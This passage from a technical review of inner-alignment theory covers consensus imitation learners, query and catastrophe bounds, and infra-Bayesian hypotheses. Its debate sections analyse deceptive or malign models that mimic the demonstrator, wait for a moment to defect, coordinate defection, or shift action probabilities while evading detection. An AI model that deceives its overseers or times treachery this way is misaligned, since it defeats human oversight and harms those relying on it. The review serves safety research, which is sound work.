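E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

The sum runs over all steps, and E is the average over possible histories. The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities, but the number of queries may be infinite. For example, if θ fell as 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum but the learner would never stop asking. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query goes to zero.

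The dependence on α is cubic because the imitator sees the right answer only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first consider a predictor that sees the right answer at every step, and show that the squares of the missing probability have a finite sum. The imitator asks with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ. They don't know whether the cubic dependence is necessary.

The constants are huge. With two actions, w at 1 in 100 and α at 1 in 100,000, s is about 5 × 10^18. The limit on queries then exceeds the number of steps taken until step 5 × 10^18. Reaching that step would take about 150,000 years at a million steps per second.

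A small α also makes the true policy unlikely to drop out of the plausible set. The chance that it ever does is at most α/w, or one in a thousand with these figures. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true policy's weight, which starts at 1/w. When the demonstrator takes an action, Bayes' rule multiplies this reciprocal by m/d, where d is the probability the true policy gave the action and m is the weighted average of the probabilities all the policies gave it. Averaged over the demonstrator's possible actions, m/d is at most 1, so the reciprocal never rises in expectation. By a standard result for such quantities, its chance of ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α/w.

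The designer should therefore set α well below w, but doesn't know w. Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on estimating it.

Their one experiment shows how pessimistic the query limit can be. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients, using four yes-or-no features such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives about half a million possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times likelier under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α at 10^(−14), the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations. The theorem's limit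 would be useful only after some 10^50 steps. But the experiment is an easy test, because its hypothesis class is small, contains the truth and has no malign hypotheses.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The other main theorem concerns disasters. Let B be any event that could happen within the first t steps, and let P be its probability if the demonstrator chose every action. Let p be the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the plausible set throughout. The theorem states that

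p ≤ t²s / L³, where L = ln(t²s / 27P) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3P^(1/3))).

As P goes to zero, L grows without limit and p goes to zero. Including the chance that the true policy drops out, the overall probability of B is at most p + α/w.

The proof starts from the factor of 1 + θ per step, where θ is the query probability. These factors multiply over a history, so if the query probabilities add up to 1, the history is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the demonstrator, and if they add up to 10, at most about 22,000 times as likely. But the query theorem limits θ only on average, and an unlikely event might be one in which the learner keeps querying for unusually long. Allowing for this weakens the result to a power of a logarithm.

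The guarantee is numerically very weak. With the same w, α and two actions, it keeps p below one in a thousand over 1,000 steps only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−730,000,000). Few events that anyone worries about are that unlikely, unless the demonstrator would never cause them. Christiano asked for a guarantee closer to what a user would want, that catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times as likely as with the human in charge, and suggested that the number of queries would have to grow at least like 1/ε. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the weakness lay in his proof technique rather than the algorithm.

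This theorem also needs a fairness assumption that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether an action came from the imitator or the person. Kosoy pointed out that the same action is a physically different event when an AI takes it than when a user does, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

### Why the environment never has to reset

Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could practice in many episodes, each starting afresh. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driver who gets a new car after every crash. They contrast this with a software sales representative who deals with clients by email. The representative can't restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate what every client will need.

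Resets matter because small errors compound. An imitator that learned from the demonstrator's own situations may make one mistake, reach a situation the demonstrator would never have reached, and make more mistakes there. In a simple scheme that Cohen and colleagues cite, an error rate of ε per action can grow to T²ε over an episode of T steps. With one error per million actions and 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1, which gives no guarantee.

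The consensus learner has no separate training phase. If its plausible policies disagree in an unfamiliar situation, it asks the demonstrator before acting. The theorems about it, like the dominance property of the universal prior, apply to the one history that actually occurs, so they don't require any situation to occur twice. The learner predicts only the demonstrator, so it doesn't need to learn how the environment works. However, the demonstrator must remain available indefinitely.

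### A simulator that waits for its moment

Suppose one policy in the plausible set comes from a simulated civilization and has matched the demonstrator perfectly for a million steps. The inhabitants then choose a moment to attack, and their policy gives "approve" a probability of 1 while the true policy gives "refuse" a probability of 1. The lowest probability for each action is zero, so the learner is certain to ask the demonstrator, who refuses. That refutes the civilization's policy, so the attack achieves nothing except causing one question. This holds even if the civilization's policy has 2^200 times as much weight as the true policy, provided α is below about 2^(−200). With a larger α, the true policy would not be in the plausible set.

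When the demonstrator's behavior is partly random, the inhabitants have more room to influence the learner's actions. Suppose the true policy approves with probability 0.5 and the simulator assigns approval 0.9. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, which leaves a query probability of 0.4. Half of the queries lead to approval, so the learner's payments end in approval 70% of the time instead of 50%. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen acknowledged that a treacherous model could shift probability toward an action it slightly prefers among those the demonstrator might take. The simulator loses an average of about 0.74 bits per query to the true policy, so one with a 200-bit lead could continue for roughly 270 queries before the lead was gone, and for longer before it dropped out of the set.

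In the same discussion, Hubinger also suggested that many deceptive models could cooperate by imitating the true policy perfectly until it drops out of the plausible set, then all defect together. Cohen answered that this will never happen if α is low enough, and won't take long if α is too high. The α/w limit supports his first claim, because models that copy the true policy's predictions exactly can't reduce its share of the weight.

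The answer is less secure if no policy on the list is exactly right. Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, discussed this with Cohen under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Cohen held that his theorem covers the whole future, not any single moment, and that there will be some best benign model. Demski replied with an example in which 100 models all predict a woman called Sally well in ordinary situations, and each happens to be right about different quirks. A benign model correctly predicts how she feels about flowers, and a malign one correctly predicts how she feels about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of her life, the benign model predicts her less well than the malign one and drops out, and the remaining models may all be malign. He added that without an exactly correct hypothesis there need not be a single best one, and that Bayesian weights can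 shift back and forth between hypotheses forever.

### Many bad hypotheses, many questions

Christiano's main objection was that such a learner may need an enormous number of answers. His example has N hypotheses about a predictable person, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. The table shows the example for N = 4, where "a" is the safe action and "b" is the catastrophic one.

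| Hypothesis | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | a | a | a | a |
| Bad 1 | b | a | a | b |
| Bad 2 | a | b | a | b |
| Bad 3 | a | a | b | b |

At every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the other three. That hypothesis is wrong on decisions 1 to 3 and right on decision 4. A learner that treated a single disagreeing hypothesis as noise would never ask and would cause the catastrophe at decision 4. The learner can't identify the dangerous decision in advance, so it has to ask whenever the hypotheses disagree. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought the correct model of a person might have a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions hopelessly large.

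Cohen accepted the conclusion, though he observed that the decisions are not quite symmetrical because each answer rules out some of the bad hypotheses. He added that the limit he had proved was even worse than 1/w, since s grows like 1/w⁴ when α is set in proportion to w.

He nevertheless considered the example a preposterous picture of early learning. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he expected that at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true model would have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates half of the competing models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The paper similarly suggests beginning with a long run of demonstrator actions and treating the resulting weights as the new prior.

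Cohen conceded that the remaining models might eventually all be capable ones that err on purpose, each at a different time. By then the true policy's weight would depend on the ratio of the malign models' prior weight to the correct model's, and the number of questions would be at most proportional to this ratio. He didn't think that was so bad. Christiano replied that if the argument relies on an early period of rapid elimination, a theorem ought to include that period.

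Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether malign models would spread out their errors. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same especially valuable moments, so that one question would expose them all. Spreading out would wear down the humans' patience, but the benefit would go to the other malign models, not to the one that erred early. Christiano answered that a moment isn't valuable if discovery is nearly certain. If the humans will answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign models, he argued, the humans should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. Cohen objected that the learner asks after it sees a disagreement, so an attack at any moment triggers a question and the learner doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous.

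### How much weight malign hypotheses have

Both sides agreed that much depends on the ratio of malign to true prior weight. Christiano considered models with a trillion bits and said he wouldn't be surprised if specifying the intended model took 100 more bits than specifying an effective treacherous one. Those 100 bits are only one ten-billionth of the model's description, but they would make the ratio 2^100, or about 10^30.

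Cohen pointed out that stopping a single model takes only one question, not n, even if the model has n times the weight of the truth. Christiano replied that if one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, there should be about 2^100 malign models simpler than the intended one, because anyone can pad a program with useless bits, as in the attack on a KWIK learner.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is the shorter one because, as he had argued in the debate over BoMAI, it doesn't also have to decide when to betray. Christiano again answered that a short program can produce a longer one and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, a designer could just use the simplest model and wouldn't need a consensus scheme. Cohen agreed that this was his main view and said he was working on the scheme in case it was wrong.

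Kosoy at first suggested that if the ratio were very high, we would almost certainly be living in a malign simulation, and AI risk would be the least of our troubles. She later marked this argument as mistaken. Her convolved prior, which gives bridge rules a large budget, was an attempt to lower the ratio.

### Kosoy's threshold

Kosoy also sketched a simpler scheme that makes the dependence on this ratio explicit. It applies to yes-or-no predictions and hypotheses without randomness. The designer must know two numbers, a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper limit ε on the combined weight of all malign ones. The learner works like this:

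1. Discard every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.
2. At each step, add up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and call it p₀. Do the same for 1, and call it p₁.
3. Output 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. Output 1 in the reverse case.
4. Otherwise ask the user, and discard every hypothesis that was wrong.

If ε is 0.01, p₀ is 0.40 and p₁ is 0.30, the learner outputs 0. Malign hypotheses make up at most 0.01 of the 0.40, so without them 0 would still lead by at least 0.39 to 0.30. Unlike Cohen's learner, this one doesn't require unanimity. It accepts the errors that a Bayesian predictor would make anyway and asks only when malign hypotheses could have changed the answer.

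While the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This phase takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more questions follow. With ε at 2^(−20) and δ at 2^(−30), the total is about 20 + 1,024 questions. If ε/δ is 2^100, the total is about 10^30.

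The sketch makes two safety assumptions besides the limits on weight. The first is that a predictor is safe if it uses any part of the prior that contains no malign hypotheses. The second is that asking the user never turns safe behavior into unsafe behavior. Kosoy said the second could and should be questioned. She had also warned in an earlier comment that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from some harmless hypothesis.

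Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and predictable humans. For humans who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, since treachery could consist of small shifts in probability. A ratio of 1,024 would then require about a million queries. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be routine, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum.

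### Running many hypotheses at once

The schemes so far compare several hypotheses at once, while a typical trained neural network represents only one. If α is 1 in 100,000, the consensus learner might have to run 100,000 policies at every step. Christiano listed this as one of the main open problems. He thought efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so Kosoy's scheme could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

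Kosoy answered that efficient algorithms can probably consider several plausible hypotheses, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and must somehow keep track of both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano responded that nobody knows how to write down an efficient algorithm that considers several plausible hypotheses, and that a malign hypothesis has an easier task because it considers a short list of possibilities.

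In the exchange with Demski, Cohen argued that most of the work in learning is finding the best hypothesis, and that a learner has to examine the runners-up along the way, so keeping them should take little extra computation. Demski found this persuasive for explicit Bayesian methods but not for deep learning, where earlier stages of a training run are mostly worse versions of the final model. Independent training runs would be better, but 100 of them take 100 times the computation, and they may still all contain the same flaw.

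Hubinger also worried about shared flaws. He had first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained that Bayesian updating stood for the training process and that the selected models could still be deceptive. But he cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they grow. A set of such networks could agree on a wrong answer, and the learner would then never defer. When another commenter raised the same concern, Cohen said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

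Kosoy suggested ways of making the models more varied, such as different random starting points or added noise during training. She also proposed training a second model to make the opposite prediction and measuring how much harder that is. If it is nearly as easy, the data have not settled the question and the learner should ask. None of these methods has been proved to work.

### What happens when the learner asks

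Demski thought the most serious flaw was that malign hypotheses control when the learner asks. A self-driving car might hand over to its passenger during an emergency maneuver. Cohen answered that the learner imitates what the person would do if called on at that moment, so if the passenger would crash, the learner would crash even without asking. He suggested that a designer who wanted to imitate an attentive driver could look a few steps ahead and warn the person that a question was likely. He also argued that a malign hypothesis gets only one well-timed question before it loses its place, which gives it very little opportunity to influence anyone. Demski was unconvinced. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any channel to the outside world, and he noted that keeping the person attentive at all times would mean the person never stops driving.

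Christiano worried about many systems asking at once. Copies of the same learner share the same hypotheses, so a malign hypothesis that disagrees everywhere on the same day would stop them all. One answer, passed on to every copy, could refute it. But if the copies run power grids, hospitals and vehicles, waiting for that answer might itself be disastrous, and with billions of malign hypotheses this could happen repeatedly. Kosoy replied that she would avoid depending on so many systems. She would start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, and she expected its solution to be better than any that people could devise now.

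## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave part of the world unspecified, from 2020

Most of the guarantees so far need a hypothesis that is right about every observation, including observations that no decision depends on. In Demski's example, a good model of Sally dropped out because it was wrong about butter. In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can make predictions about flowers and leave butter unspecified. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* states the theory's aim as solving the problem of learning without realizability.

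### A world too large to describe

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained why infra-Bayesian hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. A learner has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the learner itself. The real world, which contains the learner, takes far more. A full description of the world would also have to predict the learner's own future choices, which the learner could change after reading the prediction.

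A Bayesian mixture cannot express this limit. All the hypotheses a bounded learner can use have low computational complexity, so their mixture assigns probability 1 to the world having low complexity too. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief". Because the belief is false, the theorems that guarantee accurate long-run predictions do not apply.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it leaves open which of them holds. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a set with one member. The set must be closed and convex, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. Such sets are called credal sets and come from the older field of imprecise probability. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval, such as a probability between 0.3 and 0.45.

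Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, states the rule for decisions. The learner chooses the action a that maximizes

min E_μ[r(a)], over all distributions μ in the set,

where r(a) is the reward for a and E_μ is its average under μ. This is a worst-case rule. Suppose somebody offers even stakes, so that a $1 bet wins or loses $1. If the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.45, a bet on 0 has an expected gain of between 10 and 40 cents, and the rule accepts it for the guaranteed 10. If the interval is 0.3 to 0.6, either bet could lose on average, so the rule declines both.

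### Betting on half of the bits

In the interview, Kosoy used a hypothesis that fixes every second bit of an endless string and allows anything for the others. In one version, every even bit is 0, so the hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 with certainty. Suppose a bettor may stake up to $1 on each bit, winning or losing the amount staked, or decline to bet.

On an even bit, a bet on 0 wins $1 under every distribution in the set. On an odd bit, a bet on either side loses $1 under some of them, so the best choice is not to bet. Over 100 bits, this plan guarantees $50. No plan guarantees more, because the set includes the distribution in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and a bet at equal stakes on a fair coin has no expected gain.

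If the rules require a bet on every bit, a bettor who picks sides by a fixed plan can lose on all 50 odd-numbered bits, and so is guaranteed nothing. If the bits don't depend on the toss, a bettor who tosses a coin for each odd-numbered bit breaks even on those bits on average and still expects $50. Kosoy notes that random choices can be strictly better than any fixed choice under the worst-case rule, which never happens in ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

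Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that an average is again a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Those predictions do harm in a world built like the one in the 2016 proofs, where each odd-numbered bit takes the value the mixture considers less likely. A Bayesian who bets on the likelier value loses $50 on the odd bits, which cancels the $50 won on the even ones.

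### Mixing and updating

A learner can put a prior over such hypotheses. To value a plan, it finds the plan's worst-case expected reward under each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by the prior. Suppose the hypothesis "even bits are 0" has weight 0.7, the hypothesis "odd bits are 1" has weight 0.3, and each leaves the other bits unspecified.

| $1 bets over 100 bits | Worst case if even bits are 0 | Worst case if odd bits are 1 | Weighted value |
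|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on even bits | $50 | −$50 | $20 |
| 1 on odd bits | −$50 | $50 | −$20 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best plan bets only on the even bits. If both laws are true, the learner could have won $100, but neither hypothesis alone guarantees that. The mixture needs a third hypothesis that combines both laws by taking the intersection of their sets.

Updating is harder than in ordinary Bayesian theory. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but the plan that was best before the update may not be best after it. A good plan often allows a loss in one situation to prevent a worse loss in another, and once the learner knows which situation it is in, the updated distributions no longer account for the other.

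Kosoy and Appel therefore generalized credal sets to infradistributions. Each member of an infradistribution is a distribution multiplied by a factor, together with a constant that the learner adds to its expected reward. The factor reflects how probable the present situation was at the start, and the constant is what the plan earns in situations that did not occur. An infradistribution can also be defined as a rule that assigns an expected value to every reward function. The expected value must never decrease when rewards increase, and the rule must be concave, which corresponds to risk aversion.

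### Cheap laws in an expensive world

Kosoy says in her interview that a hypothesis can describe the simple aspects of a world whose other aspects are very complex or even uncomputable. She does not mention runtime penalties there, but using such partial hypotheses might make those penalties do less harm when the truth is slow to compute.

Suppose the odd bits of a sequence take 2^n steps to compute and the even bits are always 0. Under a prior that divides by running time, the exact program never dominates, but a program that only checks the even bits has a penalty of 20 bits after a million symbols. If the prior penalizes a partial hypothesis only for computing its own constraints, the learner can hold a true hypothesis with a small penalty. Similarly, a law that gives a planet's position to within some margin of error takes little computation, even if exact physics is infeasible to compute.

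An ordinary mixture can do something similar with a hypothesis in which even bits are 0 and odd bits are coin tosses, but that hypothesis makes a false claim about the odd bits. A rival that predicts the odd bits correctly gains one bit of evidence on each, or 50 bits over 100 symbols. It can then outweigh the coin-toss hypothesis on the even bits, where it may be wrong. A hypothesis that leaves the odd bits unspecified need not lose weight on them, if the learner scores it suitably.

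The drawback is that the learner assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. If the odd bits are all 1 and no hypothesis in the mixture covers this, the learner keeps declining bets it would have won.

### What the learning theorems guarantee

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. A hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set. Each time the learner picks an arm, the outcome may come from any distribution in that arm's set, and which distribution it comes from may depend on everything that has happened so far.

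In Kosoy's example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and other drivers cross both routes. The total number of leisure trips has a fixed average, but the split between destinations can change unpredictably, even in response to the lights. Suppose the averages, in her units, are 0.8 for leisure trips and 0.3 for the other drivers. By her formula, if every light lasts one minute, the total waiting time is 0.35 regardless of the split. Halving the red light for beach traffic reduces it to about 0.24 if everyone goes to the beach but raises it to about 0.38 if everyone goes to the cinema. Of these two settings, equal lights are better under the worst-case rule.

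Kosoy measures learning by regret. This is the total reward that the best arm would guarantee to someone who knew the credal sets, minus the learner's expected total under nature's worst permitted behavior. She proves that the regret of her algorithm over N rounds grows roughly like √N, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, it grows only logarithmically. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

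- Each credal set depends only on the average outcome.
- The constraints on that average are linear equations.
- The reward function is convex and does not change too abruptly with the outcome.
- A fixed number of parameters describes all the hypotheses.

The second assumption excludes many laws of the form "at least" or "at most". For a family of problems that approaches such inequalities, Kosoy proves that regret can grow like N^0.9 in 21 dimensions, and the exponent gets closer to 1 as the dimension rises.

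Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover more general classes of hypotheses. Their method for a finite class is an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis has an account:

1. For each possible action, the algorithm sets a forecast such that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens.
2. It chooses an action, partly at random, that should either earn a good reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart.
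3. After the outcome, it raises the accounts of hypotheses that predicted better than the forecast and lowers those that did worse.
4. It stops considering hypotheses whose accumulated disagreement with the forecasts exceeds a limit.

Suppose the forecast for an even bit is 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. By their formula, the account of the hypothesis "even bits are 0" grows by about 71% if the bit is 0 and shrinks by about 71% if it is 1. If the forecast lies within a hypothesis's set, its account does not change. A partial law needs this kind of scoring so that it loses nothing on questions it leaves open.

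An extra account bets that the reward forecasts are too high. Without it, the forecast for an arm that always pays 0.8 could stay at 0.9 indefinitely, because 0.9 is consistent with a law that the arm pays at least 0.7.

A hypothesis is true if nature always stays within its sets, and several can be true at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error of the forecasts, measured against any true hypothesis, is at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. A forecast that rules out everything the hypothesis permits counts as an error of 1. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12. A learner with low regret on all the true hypotheses does at least about as well as the best guarantee that any of them provides. In the betting example, if the class includes the law "even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1" and that law is true, the learner's average winnings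 approach $1 per bit.

Appel and Kosoy also study reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their bound on the regret over T episodes is on the order of √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and taking the formula literally, the bound falls to an average regret of 0.1 per episode after about 40 million episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient. The bound assumes that each episode starts afresh, and Kosoy told Filan that guarantees in learning theory usually assume the environment is reversible. Such guarantees therefore do not protect a learner from a single disaster that it can't undo.

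### How detailed a useful law must be

The set of all distributions is a true hypothesis about any world, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. A useful hypothesis has to exclude enough distributions to make some plan worth following. One skeptic argued in a forum discussion that infra-Bayesian laws, like Bayesian hypotheses, would probably need to be infeasibly detailed, so nobody can fully adopt either kind of reasoning and the choice is between two idealizations. The skeptic conceded that infra-Bayesian laws need less detail than Bayesian hypotheses, but thought the theory was unnecessarily paranoid.

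Appel and Kosoy illustrate the difficulty with a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and inanimate objects with ordinary probabilities, and the people around it with a set of probability distributions. But if the set permits people to do anything, no cooking plan guarantees a meal, because somebody might knock over every pot. To rule this out, the hypothesis needs a law that people rarely knock over pots, and similar laws for every other way a meal could fail.

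Appel and Kosoy say only that partial models "may be much easier to specify and learn" in rich environments. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a partial answer, in which the learner merges many detailed states of a decision process into a few coarse ones and uses credal sets to account for the details lost in merging. The learner can then ignore the detailed dynamics and still have a guarantee for the full process. The guarantee's strength depends on how much the hidden details can affect the reward. Nobody has shown that a description of the real world can be both coarse enough to compute and precise enough to be useful.

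### Why a simulator hypothesis survives

A simulator hypothesis is a set with one member, so an infra-Bayesian mixture can include it, just as an ordinary mixture can. The worst-case rule does not reduce its influence, because the rule applies within each hypothesis and the prior still weights the results. Suppose the simulator has 2^200 times the weight of the true partial law, and its inhabitants falsely predict that the next even bit will be 1. The learner then values a bet on 1 at almost exactly $1, makes the bet and loses. In the betting market, if only these two accounts mattered, the forecast would favor the false bit by 2^400 to 1, because the formula squares the ratio of the accounts.

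Like dominance, the error limit caps the total error but does not restrict when it occurs. If the market starts with 2^700 hypotheses and δ is 0.01, the limit is about 490.

Leaving part of the world unspecified could shorten the direct hypothesis, but it could also shorten the simulator, which need not specify anything its inhabitants don't care about. A partial law about the physical world still needs a bridge rule. A designer could put both hypotheses into a single set so that the worst case covers both. The learner would then rely only on what the two have in common. But if the set included every program that fits the record, it would permit almost any future, so the worst case would guarantee almost nothing.

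Kosoy's proposal for removing the bridge rule is a further theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she discussed in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022).

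## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the removal of bridge rules, from 2021

The laws of physics, whether partial or complete, do not specify where in the universe an observer's data come from. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, proposed hypotheses that need no bridge rule to supply this location. Each hypothesis describes the physical world together with the outputs of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which of those computations the world runs. Since the agent is itself a program, it can check whether the world runs that program and on what inputs, so the hypothesis does not have to describe the agent's location.

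### The cost of a first-person hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel call an agent Cartesian if a fixed boundary separates it from its environment, so that its hypotheses have to describe its own observations and actions. Universal induction is Cartesian. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule such a predictor needs is probably longer than the laws of physics.

In pure prediction, a bridge rule should add little loss, because by dominance universal induction incurs at most about a thousand bits more log loss than any thousand-bit predictor. Kosoy and Appel argue that learning can take much longer when actions are involved. An agent that earns a reward only for entering the right n-digit password may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with n. The bridge rule's extra length also matters when a competing hypothesis is malign. A consensus learner defers when plausible hypotheses disagree.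 If the malign program is 500 bits shorter than the true one, the learner would need an extremely low plausibility threshold to keep considering the true one.

First-person descriptions also make some absurd hypotheses short. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. When hypotheses are written in terms of pixels, "ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, then the constants of nature change" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. If the added clause takes 20 bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Described in terms of particles, a black camera image is a very complicated event with no special role in nature. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physicalist version of the hypothesis would need about as many extra bits as the agent's source code.

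### Computations paired with physical states

The theory starts with a finite list of programs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most are wrong, such as those in which a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 16. An agent that hasn't run the programs cannot always tell which assignment is right. Programs that never halt get outputs too, which is harmless because no evidence could count for or against those outputs.

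Each hypothesis also has its own set Φ of possible physical states or histories. One hypothesis might use quantum fields and another household objects. The hypothesis itself, Θ, is a set of joint beliefs about Γ and Φ, and the agent applies the worst-case rule to this set. Its members are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. The set is closed and convex, and if it includes a contribution, it also includes every smaller one.

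The joint belief links physics to computation. If somebody runs a program on a computer, the number on the screen should match the program's output. An agent that knows neither can still be sure that they match.

### The bridge transform

As Kosoy explained to Filan, a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this precise. It extends each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x with a set α of all the computational universes consistent with the physical facts. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the world runs that program.

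Br(Θ), the bridge transform of Θ, consists of all contributions over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

1. Only triples in which y belongs to α have any weight.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace y with s(y) in every triple. Delete the weight of any triple in which s(y) is not in α, then drop α. The resulting contribution over pairs must belong to Θ.

The second condition tests whether the physical facts are compatible with every computational universe in α. If they are, replacing y with any other member of α should give another possibility that the hypothesis already allows.

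### A screen and two programs

Suppose two programs, P and Q, each output 0 or 1. The four computational universes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. The physical world is a screen that is off, shows 0 or shows 1. According to the hypothesis, the screen shows P's output whenever it is on, and everything else is unknown.

| Screen | Computational universes that fit | Largest permitted α | Programs that must be running |
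|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 00, 01, 10, 11 | {00, 01, 10, 11} | None |
| Shows 0 | 00, 01 | {00, 01} | P |
| Shows 1 | 10, 11 | {10, 11} | P |

If the screen shows 1, the set {00, 10} would leave P's output open. Condition 2 lets us change 10 to 00, which gives a world where P outputs 0 and the screen shows 1. The hypothesis rules this out, so the transform excludes the set. The set {10, 11} is allowed because changing Q's output never conflicts with the screen.

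The link between program and screen can also be probabilistic. Suppose the screen is always on but faulty, and 40% of the time it shows a coin toss instead of P's output. If P outputs 1, the screen shows 1 with probability 0.8, and if P outputs 0, it shows 1 with probability 0.2. These two distributions overlap by 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two outputs, this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running. P therefore runs with probability at least 0.6, which matches the 60% of the time that the screen shows P's output.

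The theory uses sets of distributions because the method requires genuine ignorance about a program's output. Suppose an agent instead assigns probability one half to each of Q's outputs, 0 and 1, and the proposed contribution treats Q as certainly not running. Condition 2 lets us change every 0 to a 1, which raises the probability of 1 from one half to one. That contradicts the agent's belief, so the transform rejects the contribution. Kosoy notes that the transform fails with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, implying roughly that every program is always running.

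### How the agent finds itself

An agent's program takes the history of its actions and observations and returns its next action. Kosoy illustrates the search with an agent that may see a red room. If it does, its program decides whether to lift its left or right hand. The agent checks whether the hypothesized world would look different depending on that decision. If so, the world runs the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

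Kosoy had earlier suggested shortening the bridge rule by letting it refer to the agent's source code. In the new theory the agent looks up its own code, so the reference adds nothing to the length of a hypothesis. This requires the agent to know its own code, which a program can obtain by standard techniques.

The number of copies of the agent has no effect. Kosoy asks what would count as two copies of an AI. Two servers in separate rooms might, but it is less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors would. She concludes that, for any given history of observations, a world either runs the agent or doesn't.

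A world that never runs the agent can't influence its choices, and a world that runs it on every possible input has little influence, because what happens in either world doesn't depend on what the agent decides. This helps with a worry Christiano raised about Kosoy's convolved prior. A very short program can run every other program, so it would contain the agent with every possible history, but it would usually have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

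To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program acts as the policy prescribes, then takes the worst expected loss (negative reward). The restriction applies only to real histories, those in which the world ran the agent at every earlier step. Without this limit, the agent would have to take into account copies started with fake memories, and Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They call this part of the theory tentative.

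The paper also compares its theory with the Cartesian one. If there is a boundary between the agent and its environment, and nothing can simulate the agent on a history that doesn't occur, both theories assign every policy the same loss. They differ when something simulates the agent, because a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulations as well.

### The simulators' lead without bridge rules

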